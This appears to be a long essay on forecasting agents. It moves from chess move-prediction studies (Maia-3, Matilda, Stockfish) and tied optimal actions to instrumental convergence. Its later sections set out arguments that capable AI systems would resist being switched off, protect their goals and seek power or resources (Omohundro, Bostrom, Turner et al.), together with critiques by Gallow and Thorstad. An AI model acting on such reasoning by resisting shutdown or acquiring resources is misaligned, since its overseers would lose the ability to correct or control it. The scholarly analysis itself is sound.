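Suppose Maia-3 assigns a 50% probability to capturing a pawn and 30% to retreating a knight, but Stockfish finds that the capture loses a piece four moves later. A club player will often capture the pawn anyway. A player rated 3000 will usually see the problem, so a forecast for that player should move some probability from the capture to the retreat.

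The table gives the share of moves that each system guessed correctly. The figures for Matilda include a small learned description of each player.

| Player's rating | Moves tested | Maia-3 | Matilda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 723,280 | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| 2600–2700 | 283,467 | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| 2700–2800 | 113,470 | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| 2800–2900 | 313,492 | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 89,426 | 59.8% | 64.1% |
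| 3000 and above | 36,650 | 61.1% | 68.4% |

The first three rows don't show that engine scores help only above 2800, because Matilda had no engine scores for most of the moves in those rows. Stockfish scored every position from players above 2800, but below that it scored only the rapid games, and almost all the games there were blitz. In the few rapid games between 2700 and 2800, Matilda's log loss was 6.8% lower than Maia-3's, though that could be partly because Maia-3 was trained only on blitz games.

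To isolate the effect of the engine scores, Carlson trained two versions of the system on the same moves by players rated above 2800 and gave the scores to only one. This set of moves was smaller than the one used for the table. The scores lowered log loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for 2900 to 3000 and 9.6% above 3000. The version without scores was only about 0.5% better than Maia-3, so the extra training on strong players' games explains little of the gain. Scores from Leela instead of Stockfish produced similar gains below 3000 and a somewhat smaller one above.

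Knowing which moves are good helps predict what the strongest players will do, but the best move alone is a poor guess. In the positions from Carlson's controlled comparison, players above 2800 chose Stockfish's top move about 49% of the time, while Maia-3 matches about 61% of such players' moves. Engines don't account for which good moves look natural to people, and Maia-3 doesn't check whether a natural move loses a piece.

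The gain came entirely from positions where the player chose Stockfish's top move. It was largest, at 41%, when the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a mistake and the player found Stockfish's move instead. When the player chose a move other than Stockfish's top one, the scores made the forecast about 4% worse. They still improved it overall because these players chose Stockfish's top move so often.

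This forecaster is also better at chess than the people it predicts, since Stockfish would beat any of them. Matilda's success shows that strong players' choices contain a regularity that a forecaster can use if it can work out the good moves, but not that an ordinary onlooker would find a 3000-rated player easier to predict than a 2000-rated one.

Knowing who is playing helped much less. The learned description of each player added 0.2 percentage points to accuracy for players rated above 3000. It lowered log loss by 1.4% for players rated 1000 to 1250 but by only 0.3% for those rated 2250 to 2500. Carlson suggests that weaker players have more room for personal habits because more moves seem reasonable to them. The reduction in log loss exceeded 1% for players above 2900, but their descriptions probably capture some of their strength as well as their style.

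Matilda's results come from a single-author preprint published in July 2026, and each model in it was trained only once. The top band contains only 105 players, and the ten most active made 39% of its moves. Still, Matilda's predictions were better than Maia-3's for 91% of those players. Rapid games make up about a quarter of the band, while Maia-3 was trained on blitz. On blitz games alone, and without the descriptions of individual players, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%.

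### Experts who look erratic

In *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), Zhong, Huang and Greenberg report results that seem to contradict this. They sorted Lichess players into seven rating groups, from 1000 and below to 2250 and above, and built a separate model for each. They found that middlegame moves were hardest to predict for the weakest and strongest groups. They suggest that novices play almost at random and experts depart from common patterns in sophisticated ways.

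Their models, however, only count how often a move followed the previous four half-moves in their training games. They have no representation of the board, so they can't take into account whether a piece is under attack and can even predict an illegal move. This matters less in the opening, because players often follow known sequences. By move 25 a position is usually new, and the last four half-moves don't show where most of the pieces are.

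They also tested whether the models could identify the group a game came from. Given the first 16 half-moves, the models put 43% of the strongest players' games in the right group. Given 100 half-moves, they got only 15% right, barely better than the 14% expected from random guessing among seven groups. The strongest players have recognisable openings, but a model without access to the board position can't recognise them after the opening.

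Maia-3, which does see the board, predicts players rated 2500 to 2800 better than players rated 1500 to 1800. The experts in the two studies are similar, so most of the difference in results probably comes from the forecaster. In terms of log loss, Zhong and colleagues measured a large divergence between their forecaster and the experts, and attributed it to the experts' own variability. A weak forecaster's failure to predict someone is weak evidence that the person is unpredictable.

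### Openings, clocks and hidden engines

Strong players look more predictable than they are in new positions because they memorise openings. The studies of Maia and Maia-3 leave out the early moves for this reason, but Carlson kept nearly all of them. Above 3000, 23% of the test moves repeated one the same player had made in the same position in an earlier game, so some of the rise to 68% in the top band may come from repertoire. The repeated moves had little effect on the comparison between Matilda and Maia-3. Matilda's log loss was 21.9% lower than Maia-3's over all positions and 20.9% lower without the repeated moves.

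Time pressure has the opposite effect, because players with seconds left make hastier moves. When Carlson dropped the first ten half-moves and every move by a player with less than 30 seconds left, the improvement in the top band was 24.2%. Nearly all of these measurements come from fast online games. Players with two hours on the clock calculate further, which might bring their moves closer to the engine's choice, but these data can't show by how much.

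Cheating is harder to rule out. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, recalled staying away from computer chess for twenty years until the cheating accusations at the 2006 world championship match. The problem is much worse online. In the raw Lichess data for ratings above 3000, between 76% and 98% of the moves came from accounts that the site labels as bots or has flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed all of those accounts. Of 532 accounts, 154 had enough games and passed the check.

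Any cheat that Lichess had not caught would still be in the data. A cheat who consults Stockfish chooses the engine's move where the natural human move fails, which is the pattern Matilda exploits. A few such accounts could inflate the result considerably in a group this small. But the forecasts improved for 91% of the players in the top band, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were cheating.

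### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go can be used to check the cheating explanation, because until recently no engine was good enough to help a professional. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and professionals have since trained with programs stronger than themselves.

Carlson repeated the chess experiment on professional Go tournament games from 2014–15 and from 2025. A network that imitates human players made the initial forecasts, and the open-source engine KataGo scored the moves. Adding the scores lowered log loss by 1.8% for the earlier games and 2.2% for the later ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Professionals were choosing moves that a strong engine rates highly before they had strong engines, so the link between skill and the engine's choice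 doesn't depend on players having an engine.

For strong amateurs in online games from 2005 to 2015, the engine's scores made no measurable difference to the predictions. This might mean that amateurs don't calculate well enough for the scores to help predict their moves. However, the engine searched the amateur positions less deeply and left about two thirds of the candidate moves without scores, so the comparison between amateurs and professionals is weaker than the one between the two periods.

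Predictability also rose less with skill in Go than in chess. Without engine scores, the imitation network matched 52.3% of moves by amateurs ranked 5 to 6 dan, 53.5% by those ranked 7 dan and above, and 52.1% by professionals in 2014–15, who were much stronger than the amateurs.

By Carlson's counts, professional Go players played KataGo's first choice in about 33% of positions in 2014–15 and 36% in 2025. The imitation network's accuracy on professional moves also rose, from 52.1% to 55.5%. Both changes suggest that professionals' moves have become closer to the engines' since AlphaGo, but they are small for a decade in which every professional could study with a superhuman engine.

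The measurement could understate the change. The KataGo network was a small one from 2020, and its first choice may differ from that of the stronger programs professionals now study with. The counts also combine all stages of the game. Players can memorise an engine's recommendations for the opening, where the same positions recur, but by the middle of the game they have to find their own moves. Even if players' moves converged a lot in the first thirty moves, the change would therefore look small when averaged over a game of two hundred.

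## When several actions are equally good or nearly so

Leela and Stockfish can both beat any human at chess, yet in McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests they chose the same move less than half the time. Neither engine need have made a mistake for this to happen. A rational agent chooses an action with the highest expected utility, but several actions can share the highest value. If $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent, the optimal ones are

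$$A^* = \{a \in A : EU(a) = \max_{b \in A} EU(b)\}$$

and the near-optimal ones are those that fall short of the best by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$A_\varepsilon = \{a \in A : EU(a) \ge \max_{b \in A} EU(b) - \varepsilon\}$$

Suppose the bridge and the tunnel both take exactly 25 minutes and Ana cares only about time. A passenger who knows her goal, her beliefs and the state of every road still can't tell which route she will take. If $A^*$ contains $k$ actions and the forecaster doesn't know how the agent picks among them, any guess from the set has a $1/k$ chance of being right. The best forecast gives each action a probability of $1/k$, for a log loss of $\ln k$. That is 0.69 for two equally fast routes and 1.10 for three.

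### How much skill helps when options are close

Most agents have to estimate what their options are worth, and their estimates are slightly wrong. Suppose a chess player has two good moves, one with an expected score of 0.52 and the other 0.51. He judges each with a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, then plays the move that looks better. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so the probability that he plays the better move is

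$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.01}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its centre. The table also gives the chance that two equally skilled players choose the same move, if their errors are independent, and how much expected score a player loses on average by sometimes choosing the worse move.

| Typical error ($\sigma$) | Plays the better move | Two such players agree | Average score lost |
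|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 50% | 0.0047 |
| 0.02 | 64% | 54% | 0.0036 |
| 0.005 | 92% | 86% | 0.0008 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The agreement column matters to a forecaster who predicts by asking what he would play himself. If he and the player are equally good, both with an error of 0.02, his predictions are little better than a coin toss. Players who learned from the same books share some of their errors, so they would agree more often than this.

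In this example skill makes the player more predictable, but predictability depends on the size of the error relative to the gap between the moves' values. If the moves were worth 0.511 and 0.510, a player with an error of 0.005 would choose the better one only 56% of the time. If the two values were exactly equal, the formula would give $\Phi(0)$, or 50%, however small the error.

A forecaster could try to find the better move by playing many games with each. If no game ended in a draw, he would need about 20,000 games with each move before a difference of 0.01 reached twice its standard error. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) reports a similar problem in games that weakened versions of Stockfish played against themselves. The best-scoring opening changed from one strength setting to another, but the changes were no larger than chance would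 produce. One deficit of about seven points shrank to two or three when the engine played new games.

### Moves that keep the result

An expected score of 0.52 reflects uncertainty about how the rest of the game will go. Two perfect players would have no such uncertainty, because each chess position has a definite result under best play. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo set out the basis for this in a 1913 paper, which Schwalbe and Walker translated into English in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997).

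The Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár later gave a way to sort the positions. You start a list with the positions in which White has already given checkmate. You then keep adding every position in which it is White's turn and at least one move leads to a position on the list, and every position in which Black has to move and all of Black's moves lead to a position on the list. When there is nothing left to add, the list contains every position from which White can force a win. You can find the positions from which Black can force a win in the same way. In the remaining positions, each side can avoid losing, so best play leads to a draw.

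Against a perfect opponent, a move can only be worth 1, ½ or 0 (a win, a draw or a loss), and every move that keeps the result is optimal. If a position is drawn and 12 of its 30 legal moves keep the draw, those 12 tie exactly. An imperfect player might rate two moves 0.52 and 0.51 when both are worth ½. His preference for the first comes only from his errors, and a perfect player would be indifferent. So an agent can become more predictable as it gets better and then less predictable as it approaches perfection.

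Programmers have computed the results of chess positions with up to seven pieces and stored them in endgame tablebases. A king and bishop can't force checkmate against a lone king, so every position in that endgame is a draw. The side with the bishop may have about twenty legal moves, none of which changes the result. Haque (2021) left out endgames of this kind when she used tablebases to test Leela, because no move in them can be a mistake. By her count, 70% of positions with a king and rook on each side are draws, as are 58% with a king and queen on each side.

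In winning positions, too, several moves often lead to the same result. In one seven-piece endgame, the longest forced win takes 549 moves if White wins as fast as possible and Black resists as long as possible. Only one move wins on about 13% of White's turns. On another 73%, several moves win but one is the fastest, and on the remaining 14% or so, several moves tie for fastest. This win is unusually difficult, so an ordinary winning position probably offers more choice.

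When several moves lead to the same result, a forecaster needs to know what else the player wants in order to predict the move. Zermelo's definition of correct play also required the winning side to win as quickly as possible and the losing side to hold out as long as possible. This requirement distinguishes between many winning moves, but not between two moves that both hold a draw, because there is no checkmate to hurry or delay.

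Engines do not always use Zermelo's criterion. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes that Leela has an optional setting that slightly favors shorter wins. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) counted a move as correct if it kept the result, however slowly. They tested Leela on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces, all of which allowed a wrong move. With a strong network and a search of 400 steps per move, it made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. A prediction that Leela would keep the result would almost never be wrong, but when several moves keep it, that prediction doesn't identify which one Leela will play.

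Human chess players often choose between equal moves by asking which is more likely to lead the opponent into a mistake. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish rates as equal to within a tenth of a pawn and that people had reached 16.1 million times in total on Lichess. After adjusting for the players' ratings, some positions consistently favoured White and others Black. The typical skew was small, about two percentage points of White's score, but it reappeared when Park compared separate groups of accounts. The study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. If it is right, moves that are equally good against a perfect opponent often aren't equally good against a person, and a forecaster who knows whom the player is facing can use this to help predict the player's move.

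### What breaks a tie

When several options are tied for best, something other than their value settles the agent's choice. In a simple program, it can be the order in which the moves are listed. If the program checks the moves one by one and replaces the best move found so far only when it finds a strictly better one, it always plays the first of the tied moves. Anyone who knows which moves are tied and the order of the list can predict which one it will play.

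Other programs are harder to predict. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and was the model for Leela, plays the move that its search has explored most often. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaZero breaks ties at random. Leela can vary even without deliberate randomness. By default it searches on several processor threads at once, and Haque found that it then gave different results on different runs, so she limited it to a single thread to make its choices repeatable.

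Chance events during training can settle a choice before the program plays a serious game. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes four training runs that differed in their random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. It reports how much probability each network gave to Black's two main replies in the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
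|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

According to chess theory, there is no major difference between the two replies, a knight move and a pawn move. If a forecaster knew everything about the training method except the seed, his best forecast would be the average across training runs, which is 49% for the knight move and 45% for the pawn move. After watching the program play this opening a few times, he could predict its preference with about 90% confidence, so most of his uncertainty came from not knowing its strategy. These are the network's preferences before any search, so its moves in a real game might differ.

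The same study compared how AlphaZero's first moves changed during training with how human first moves changed over five centuries. It measured their variety in bits of entropy, where 1 bit corresponds to two equally likely moves, 2 bits to four, and so on. AlphaZero began with all 20 possible first moves equally likely, or 4.32 bits. After training, three runs had between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to about seven or eight equally likely moves. Human first moves became more varied over time. Recorded games from before 1800 have only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, top players' first moves had 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves.

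Both AlphaZero and human players got much better over these periods, but AlphaZero's first move became easier to guess while the human first move became harder. AlphaZero started by giving weight to bad moves and learned to drop them, whereas people started with one good move and discovered that others were about as good. The comparison is rough, since only 135 recorded games survive from before 1800 and AlphaZero's figures include randomness added to make it explore. But it suggests that improvement moves players toward the set of near-optimal moves, and that whether this makes them more predictable depends on where they started.

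### Players trained to be different

Zahavy and colleagues trained ten strong versions of AlphaZero to play differently from one another. The players shared one network, which took a label identifying the player as an extra input. One player was rewarded only for winning. The other nine also earned a bonus for reaching positions in which the pieces stood on different squares than in their most similar teammate's positions. The bonus fell to zero once the difference reached a set size, so the players had no reason to keep sacrificing good moves to differ further.

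The players developed recognisable habits. One tended to develop its bishop on the long diagonal, and another castled late and sometimes on the less common side. The researchers then had the team choose moves in 3,233 opening positions and counted how many different moves the players chose in each. The average was 1.26 with almost no search. It rose to 2.45 when each player explored 400 continuations, the amount used in training, and fell to 1.65 with 100,000. The fall fits the example of the two close moves, since more search should mean smaller errors. However, the players agreed most with almost no search, so more search does not always increase agreement.

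The team was strong despite this variety. Its best player was 30 Elo points stronger than an ordinary AlphaZero trained on the same number of games (an expected score of about 0.54 against it). Picking a suitable player for each opening raised the team's advantage to 50 points (about 0.57). The 30-point gain is for the best player only, so the other players' styles may have made them weaker. The researchers also rewarded the players for differing, so we can't learn from this experiment how much strong players differ without that reward.

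Differences in style mattered more in unusual positions. Zahavy and colleagues tested the players on puzzles collected or composed to confuse chess engines. Different players solved different puzzles, and the team together solved more than a single AlphaZero did. Two players can therefore be about equally good in ordinary games but differ in how well they handle unusual positions.

### Equally accurate models that decide cases differently

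Machine learning produces the same kind of tie between whole models. Suppose a bank trains two models to predict which of 1,000 loan applicants will repay, and each is right about 900 of them. If both are wrong about the same 100 people, they agree on everyone. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 180 people, and if they are never wrong about the same person, they disagree on 200. Someone who knows only that the bank uses a 90% accurate model can't predict its decisions about the applicants on whom the two models disagree.

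The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the test data, and argues that such models can behave very differently in real use. AlphaZero's replies to the Ruy Lopez are a small example, since the training method determined how well the program played but left its choice of reply to chance.

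### When ties do no harm

An exact tie between actions doesn't make it harder to predict the result the agent is aiming at. Ana's passenger can predict when they will reach the airport, because both routes take 25 minutes. A chess spectator can predict that a king and bishop against a lone king will end in a draw without predicting any of the moves.

Small losses from near-ties add up. If a player faces 40 choices like the one between 0.52 and 0.51, and the opponent makes no mistakes, a player with an evaluation error of 0.02 loses about 0.14 points over the game, and one with an error of 0.005 loses about 0.03. A forecaster who ignores these losses will be slightly too optimistic about the more accurate player and far too optimistic about the less accurate one.

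The forecaster also has to care about the same result as the agent. If a friend is waiting for a lift at the far end of the bridge, Ana's route matters a great deal to him, even if it makes no difference to her. The bank can expect about as many mistakes from either of its models, so it can forecast its losses without deciding which one to use, but the applicants on whom the models disagree can't forecast whether they will get a loan until they know which model the bank has chosen.

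## Subgoals that serve almost any goal

Two models that each judge 90% of loan applicants correctly can disagree about as many as 200 in every 1,000. If each judged 99% correctly, they could disagree about at most 20, because one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Forecasters therefore converge on the same answers as they improve, but the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that agents don't converge on the same goals as they get better at achieving them. More data and computing power will often correct a program's prediction errors, but they won't change its goals.

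Still, if some actions help with nearly every goal, a forecaster might predict them without knowing the agent's goal, just as a driving instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will go. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same subgoals.

### The chess robot

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that very intelligent adults kept disputing the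 argument.

Similar reasoning produces other drives. If someone changed the robot's goal to playing draughts, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to protect its goal. More computing power would help it find better moves, so it has a reason to acquire more.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned this into a general thesis. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain subgoals, because these would raise their chance of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with most of their goals, but hardly anyone feels a drive to do it.

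Bostrom presented the thesis as one of three ways to predict a superintelligent agent. If its designers are competent, a forecaster can expect it to pursue the goal they chose. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have kept that person's motives. Both of these methods depend on knowing where the agent came from. The thesis requires almost no knowledge of the agent's goal. Bostrom argued that more intelligent agents are easier to predict this way, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

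He also listed exceptions, which mean that a forecaster who may not need to know an agent's goal still needs to know its circumstances. An agent might change its own goals if others can inspect them, for example to become a partner they can trust to keep a deal. It might not want to become more intelligent if thinking uses a lot of resources and it can get good advice. The larva of the sea squirt digests part of its own brain after it attaches itself permanently to a rock and has less need to process information. Even resources are worth pursuing only if they are easy enough to get. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use unlimited resources to check again and again that it had made 32, but only if it had nothing better to do with them. If it had strong rivals or poor technology, expanding might not be worth the effort.

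Subgoals can also appear in a system meant only to make predictions. To predict a physical process well, it may need to run experiments, and while building the equipment it may find that it needs stronger magnets. It then has to plan how to get them.

### A kind of action without a form or a date

A forecaster can't use the thesis to predict particular actions. Bostrom wrote that an agent might pursue a subgoal in ways that don't occur to us, especially if it is much more intelligent than we are. The chess robot could stay switched on by playing such entertaining games that nobody wants to turn it off. It could also go for years without doing anything to stay on, if nobody goes near the switch.

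The forecaster is like the amateur who knows that Deep Blue will win but not how. The amateur, though, predicts the final result from the program's goal, while the forecaster predicts an intermediate result without knowing the goal. The prediction that a firm will try to get more money fits a firm that raises its prices, one that borrows and one that sells a factory, so it is little use to a competitor who has to prepare for one of these moves.

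### Measuring power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of the thesis. It models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function $R$ represents the agent's goal by assigning each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how patient the agent is, so that a reward $t$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the expected total discounted reward the agent collects from state $s$ onward if it always acts optimally.

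They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they average its optimal value over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

They subtract $R(s)$ because the agent is already in state $s$ and can't change that reward. The fraction converts a total over all future steps into an average per step.

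In a simplified version of their main example, a robot stands in a hallway with three doors. The first turns it off permanently. The second leads to a room with two spots to stand on, and the third to a room with three. The robot can't go back through a door, and once it has chosen a spot it stays there forever.

From the entrance of a room, the robot's best plan is to walk to the spot with the highest reward and collect that reward on every later step. The total is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the reward, and the fraction in the formula cancels this factor. The power of the room is therefore the expected reward of its best spot. If the rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest of $n$ rewards averages $n/(n+1)$.

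| Door | Places to end up | Power | Share of goals for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second room | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Third room | 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The last column assumes a very patient robot, which cares only about where it ends up. The highest of the six rewards is equally likely to be in any of the six places, so it is behind the third door half the time.

In the original example both rooms have two spots, but the robot can't stay on one of the left room's spots and has to keep stepping away and coming back. For a very patient robot, the left room's power is about 0.58, compared with 0.67 for the right room, because an option is worth less if the agent can't keep it.

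### What "most" goals means

These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. If a forecaster is certain that only the off state has any reward, the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on the choice of distribution, so they compared reward functions with versions that assign the same rewards to different states.

For any reward function, we can list every way of reassigning its values to the states. In the hallway, the rewards 1 to 6 can be assigned to the six places in 720 ways. The reward of 6 is behind the third door in 360 of them, behind the second in 240, and on the off state in 120.

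The theorem compares two branches, $A$ and $B$, where $A$ contains a copy of $B$. This means that we can match every option in $B$ with an option in $A$ by swapping pairs of states. Provided that the agent can reach these states only by choosing the corresponding branch, then for every reward function

$$\#\{\text{rearrangements that favour } A\} \;\ge\; \#\{\text{rearrangements that favour } B\}$$

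The hallway shows why. If the second room's best spot has a higher reward than any in the third, swapping the rewards of its two spots with those of two spots in the third room puts the best spot in the third room. Every arrangement that favours the smaller second room therefore has a partner that favours the larger third room. Some arrangements that favour the third room have no such partner, because its best spot can be the one left out of the swap.

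A similar result for very patient agents covers being turned off. The off state is a single state that the agent can never leave, so the agent does better by avoiding it for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three quarters in the original example and shows that the tendency gets stronger as the number of matching options grows. In the video game Pac-Man, which has a huge number of ways to go on playing, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

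Seeking power is not optimal by definition, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. In it, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is better for only a third of goals. For the rest, it is a detour that keeps more options open but delays the outcome the agent wants.

### Valuable to have or rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that Bostrom's thesis claims both that certain things would be useful to almost any agent and that almost any agent is likely to pursue them. A forecaster needs the second claim, which doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

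To test it, he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random, giving every possible outcome a number for how much she wants it. He draws each number independently, from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average for every outcome. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

If an agent has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would keep her alive or make her rich. Gallow finds three biases when there are more options or when decisions have several stages.

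The first bias is toward options that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over many outcomes, some of which Sia wants and some of which she doesn't, so it is rarely very high or very low. An option with a nearly certain result is therefore more likely to be her favourite, and also more likely to be her least favourite. In Gallow's illustration with three options, she chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

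The second is toward keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will choose *a*. The three possible outcomes are keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each is equally likely to be the one she wants most, she keeps her desires two times in three.

The third is toward options that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. Each prize is equally likely to be the one she wants most, so the probability that she waits on the first day is 90%.

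This last bias resembles the result about the robot's doors, but Gallow shows that it is not a bias toward survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one of her many possible plans begins with the safe option, so she is much more likely to play. Gallow concludes that keeping one's desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and that his own results don't generally support the others.

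An action may be improbable even when agents are biased toward it. People picking a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

### Whether counting goals says anything about agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes between pursuing something and pursuing it without regard for anything else. He wants money and expects to be paid for his work, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Those who argue that AI systems will disempower humanity need to show that such systems would seek power to an extreme degree, not just that they would find it useful.

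How far an agent pursues a subgoal depends on its other goals. Bostrom's paperclip maker uses unlimited resources because it cares about nothing else that they could be used for. If it had a second goal that the extra checking would harm, it would stop much sooner. A forecaster can therefore predict the direction of a subgoal without knowing much about the agent's final goal, but needs to know a lot about the agent's goals to predict how far it will go.

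Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about how an agent will behave by counting rearranged goals. He imagines designers replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent could enter but never leave. If 100 such states replaced the off state in the hallway, the highest of the 105 independent rewards would be in Dreamland 95% of the time. The argument that agents avoid being turned off would then also imply that they almost always go to Dreamland.

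If this is right, designers have an easy way to stop agents from resisting being turned off. But a sensible agent would probably see little difference between all those ways of counting sheep and want them about equally, so we can't judge how attractive a branch is from the number of states in it. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this second answer. The theorem still holds, because it is about rearrangements. But many of the rearrangements describe strange agents that love one way of counting sheep and hate the next, and a forecaster has little reason to give those as much weight as the others.

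He makes the same point about a person who helps an old lady across the street. That person could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most rearrangements of the person's values would favour one of the crimes, but the person was never likely to end up with those values, and listing more crimes doesn't make it more likely.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem doesn't settle how hard, because it doesn't model how the agent gets its goals. It also doesn't show that an agent seeking power in their sense takes power away from others. They say they don't yet understand when such an agent will tend to do that, and they only conjecture that very patient agents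 would accumulate resources at others' expense.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorems are about optimal agents, but trained AI systems rarely act optimally, even when they do better than any person can. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which this reverses the forecast. The left branch has two possible end states, both easy to find. The right branch has three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. If the rewards are drawn as in the hallway example, the right branch has a power of 3/4 and the left a power of 2/3. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two hidden end states. For this agent, the right branch has one end state and a power of 1/2, so the left is better. To predict which branch the agent will take, we need to know which end states it has found. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking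 by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out to extend the theory from optimal agents to learned ones.

The argument also assumes that a trained system has a goal stable enough for the system to reason about what would serve it. One experiment suggests that a subgoal can appear without such reasoning. As Thorstad describes it, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to value collecting keys. In environments with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

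The agent seems to have learned to collect keys for their own sake, because training rewarded behaviour that included collecting them. An agent that collected keys only as a useful resource for opening chests would stop once it had enough. Someone who had watched this agent only where keys were scarce couldn't have told the two explanations apart, and would have predicted its behaviour wrongly where keys were plentiful.

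Thorstad argues that examples like this come from very simple systems, and that systems trained on vast amounts of human writing are less likely to make such mistakes. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked if it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. It also rejected the idea of collecting keys without opening chests.

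These answers show that the model can identify what people would want it to do. They are weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the means to act. Thorstad reports only his own conversations with one model, and he notes that a system that aimed to disempower humanity would have no reason to tell us.

Watching what systems do would be better evidence, but it would need a comparison. An agent that acquires more computing time than its task requires might have worked out that the extra time would help, but it might also be imitating something in its training data, following an ambiguous instruction, or repeating a habit that training happened to reward. Researchers could give it two versions of the same task, one in which extra computing time improves the result and one in which it clearly doesn't, and state in both how much it may use. An agent that takes extra time only when it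 helps is behaving as Omohundro and Bostrom predict, while one that takes it in both versions is more like the agent that collected keys.

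## Whether more capable AI systems behave more consistently

The chess robot has a reason to stay switched on only if it will still have the same goal tomorrow. If its goal changed from one decision to the next, a forecaster couldn't use the goal behind one decision to predict the next. Some AI researchers argue that capable agents will have consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones leave an agent worse off. If they are right, predicting an AI system by working out its best action should become more reliable as systems become more capable.

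### Losing money by going in circles

Suppose Ben prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* how a trader could exploit him. Ben starts with an apple, swaps it for a cherry, and then swaps the cherry for a banana, preferring what he gets each time. The trader now offers him an apple in return for the banana and a penny, and Ben accepts because he prefers apples to bananas. He has the apple he started with and a penny less, and the trader can begin again.

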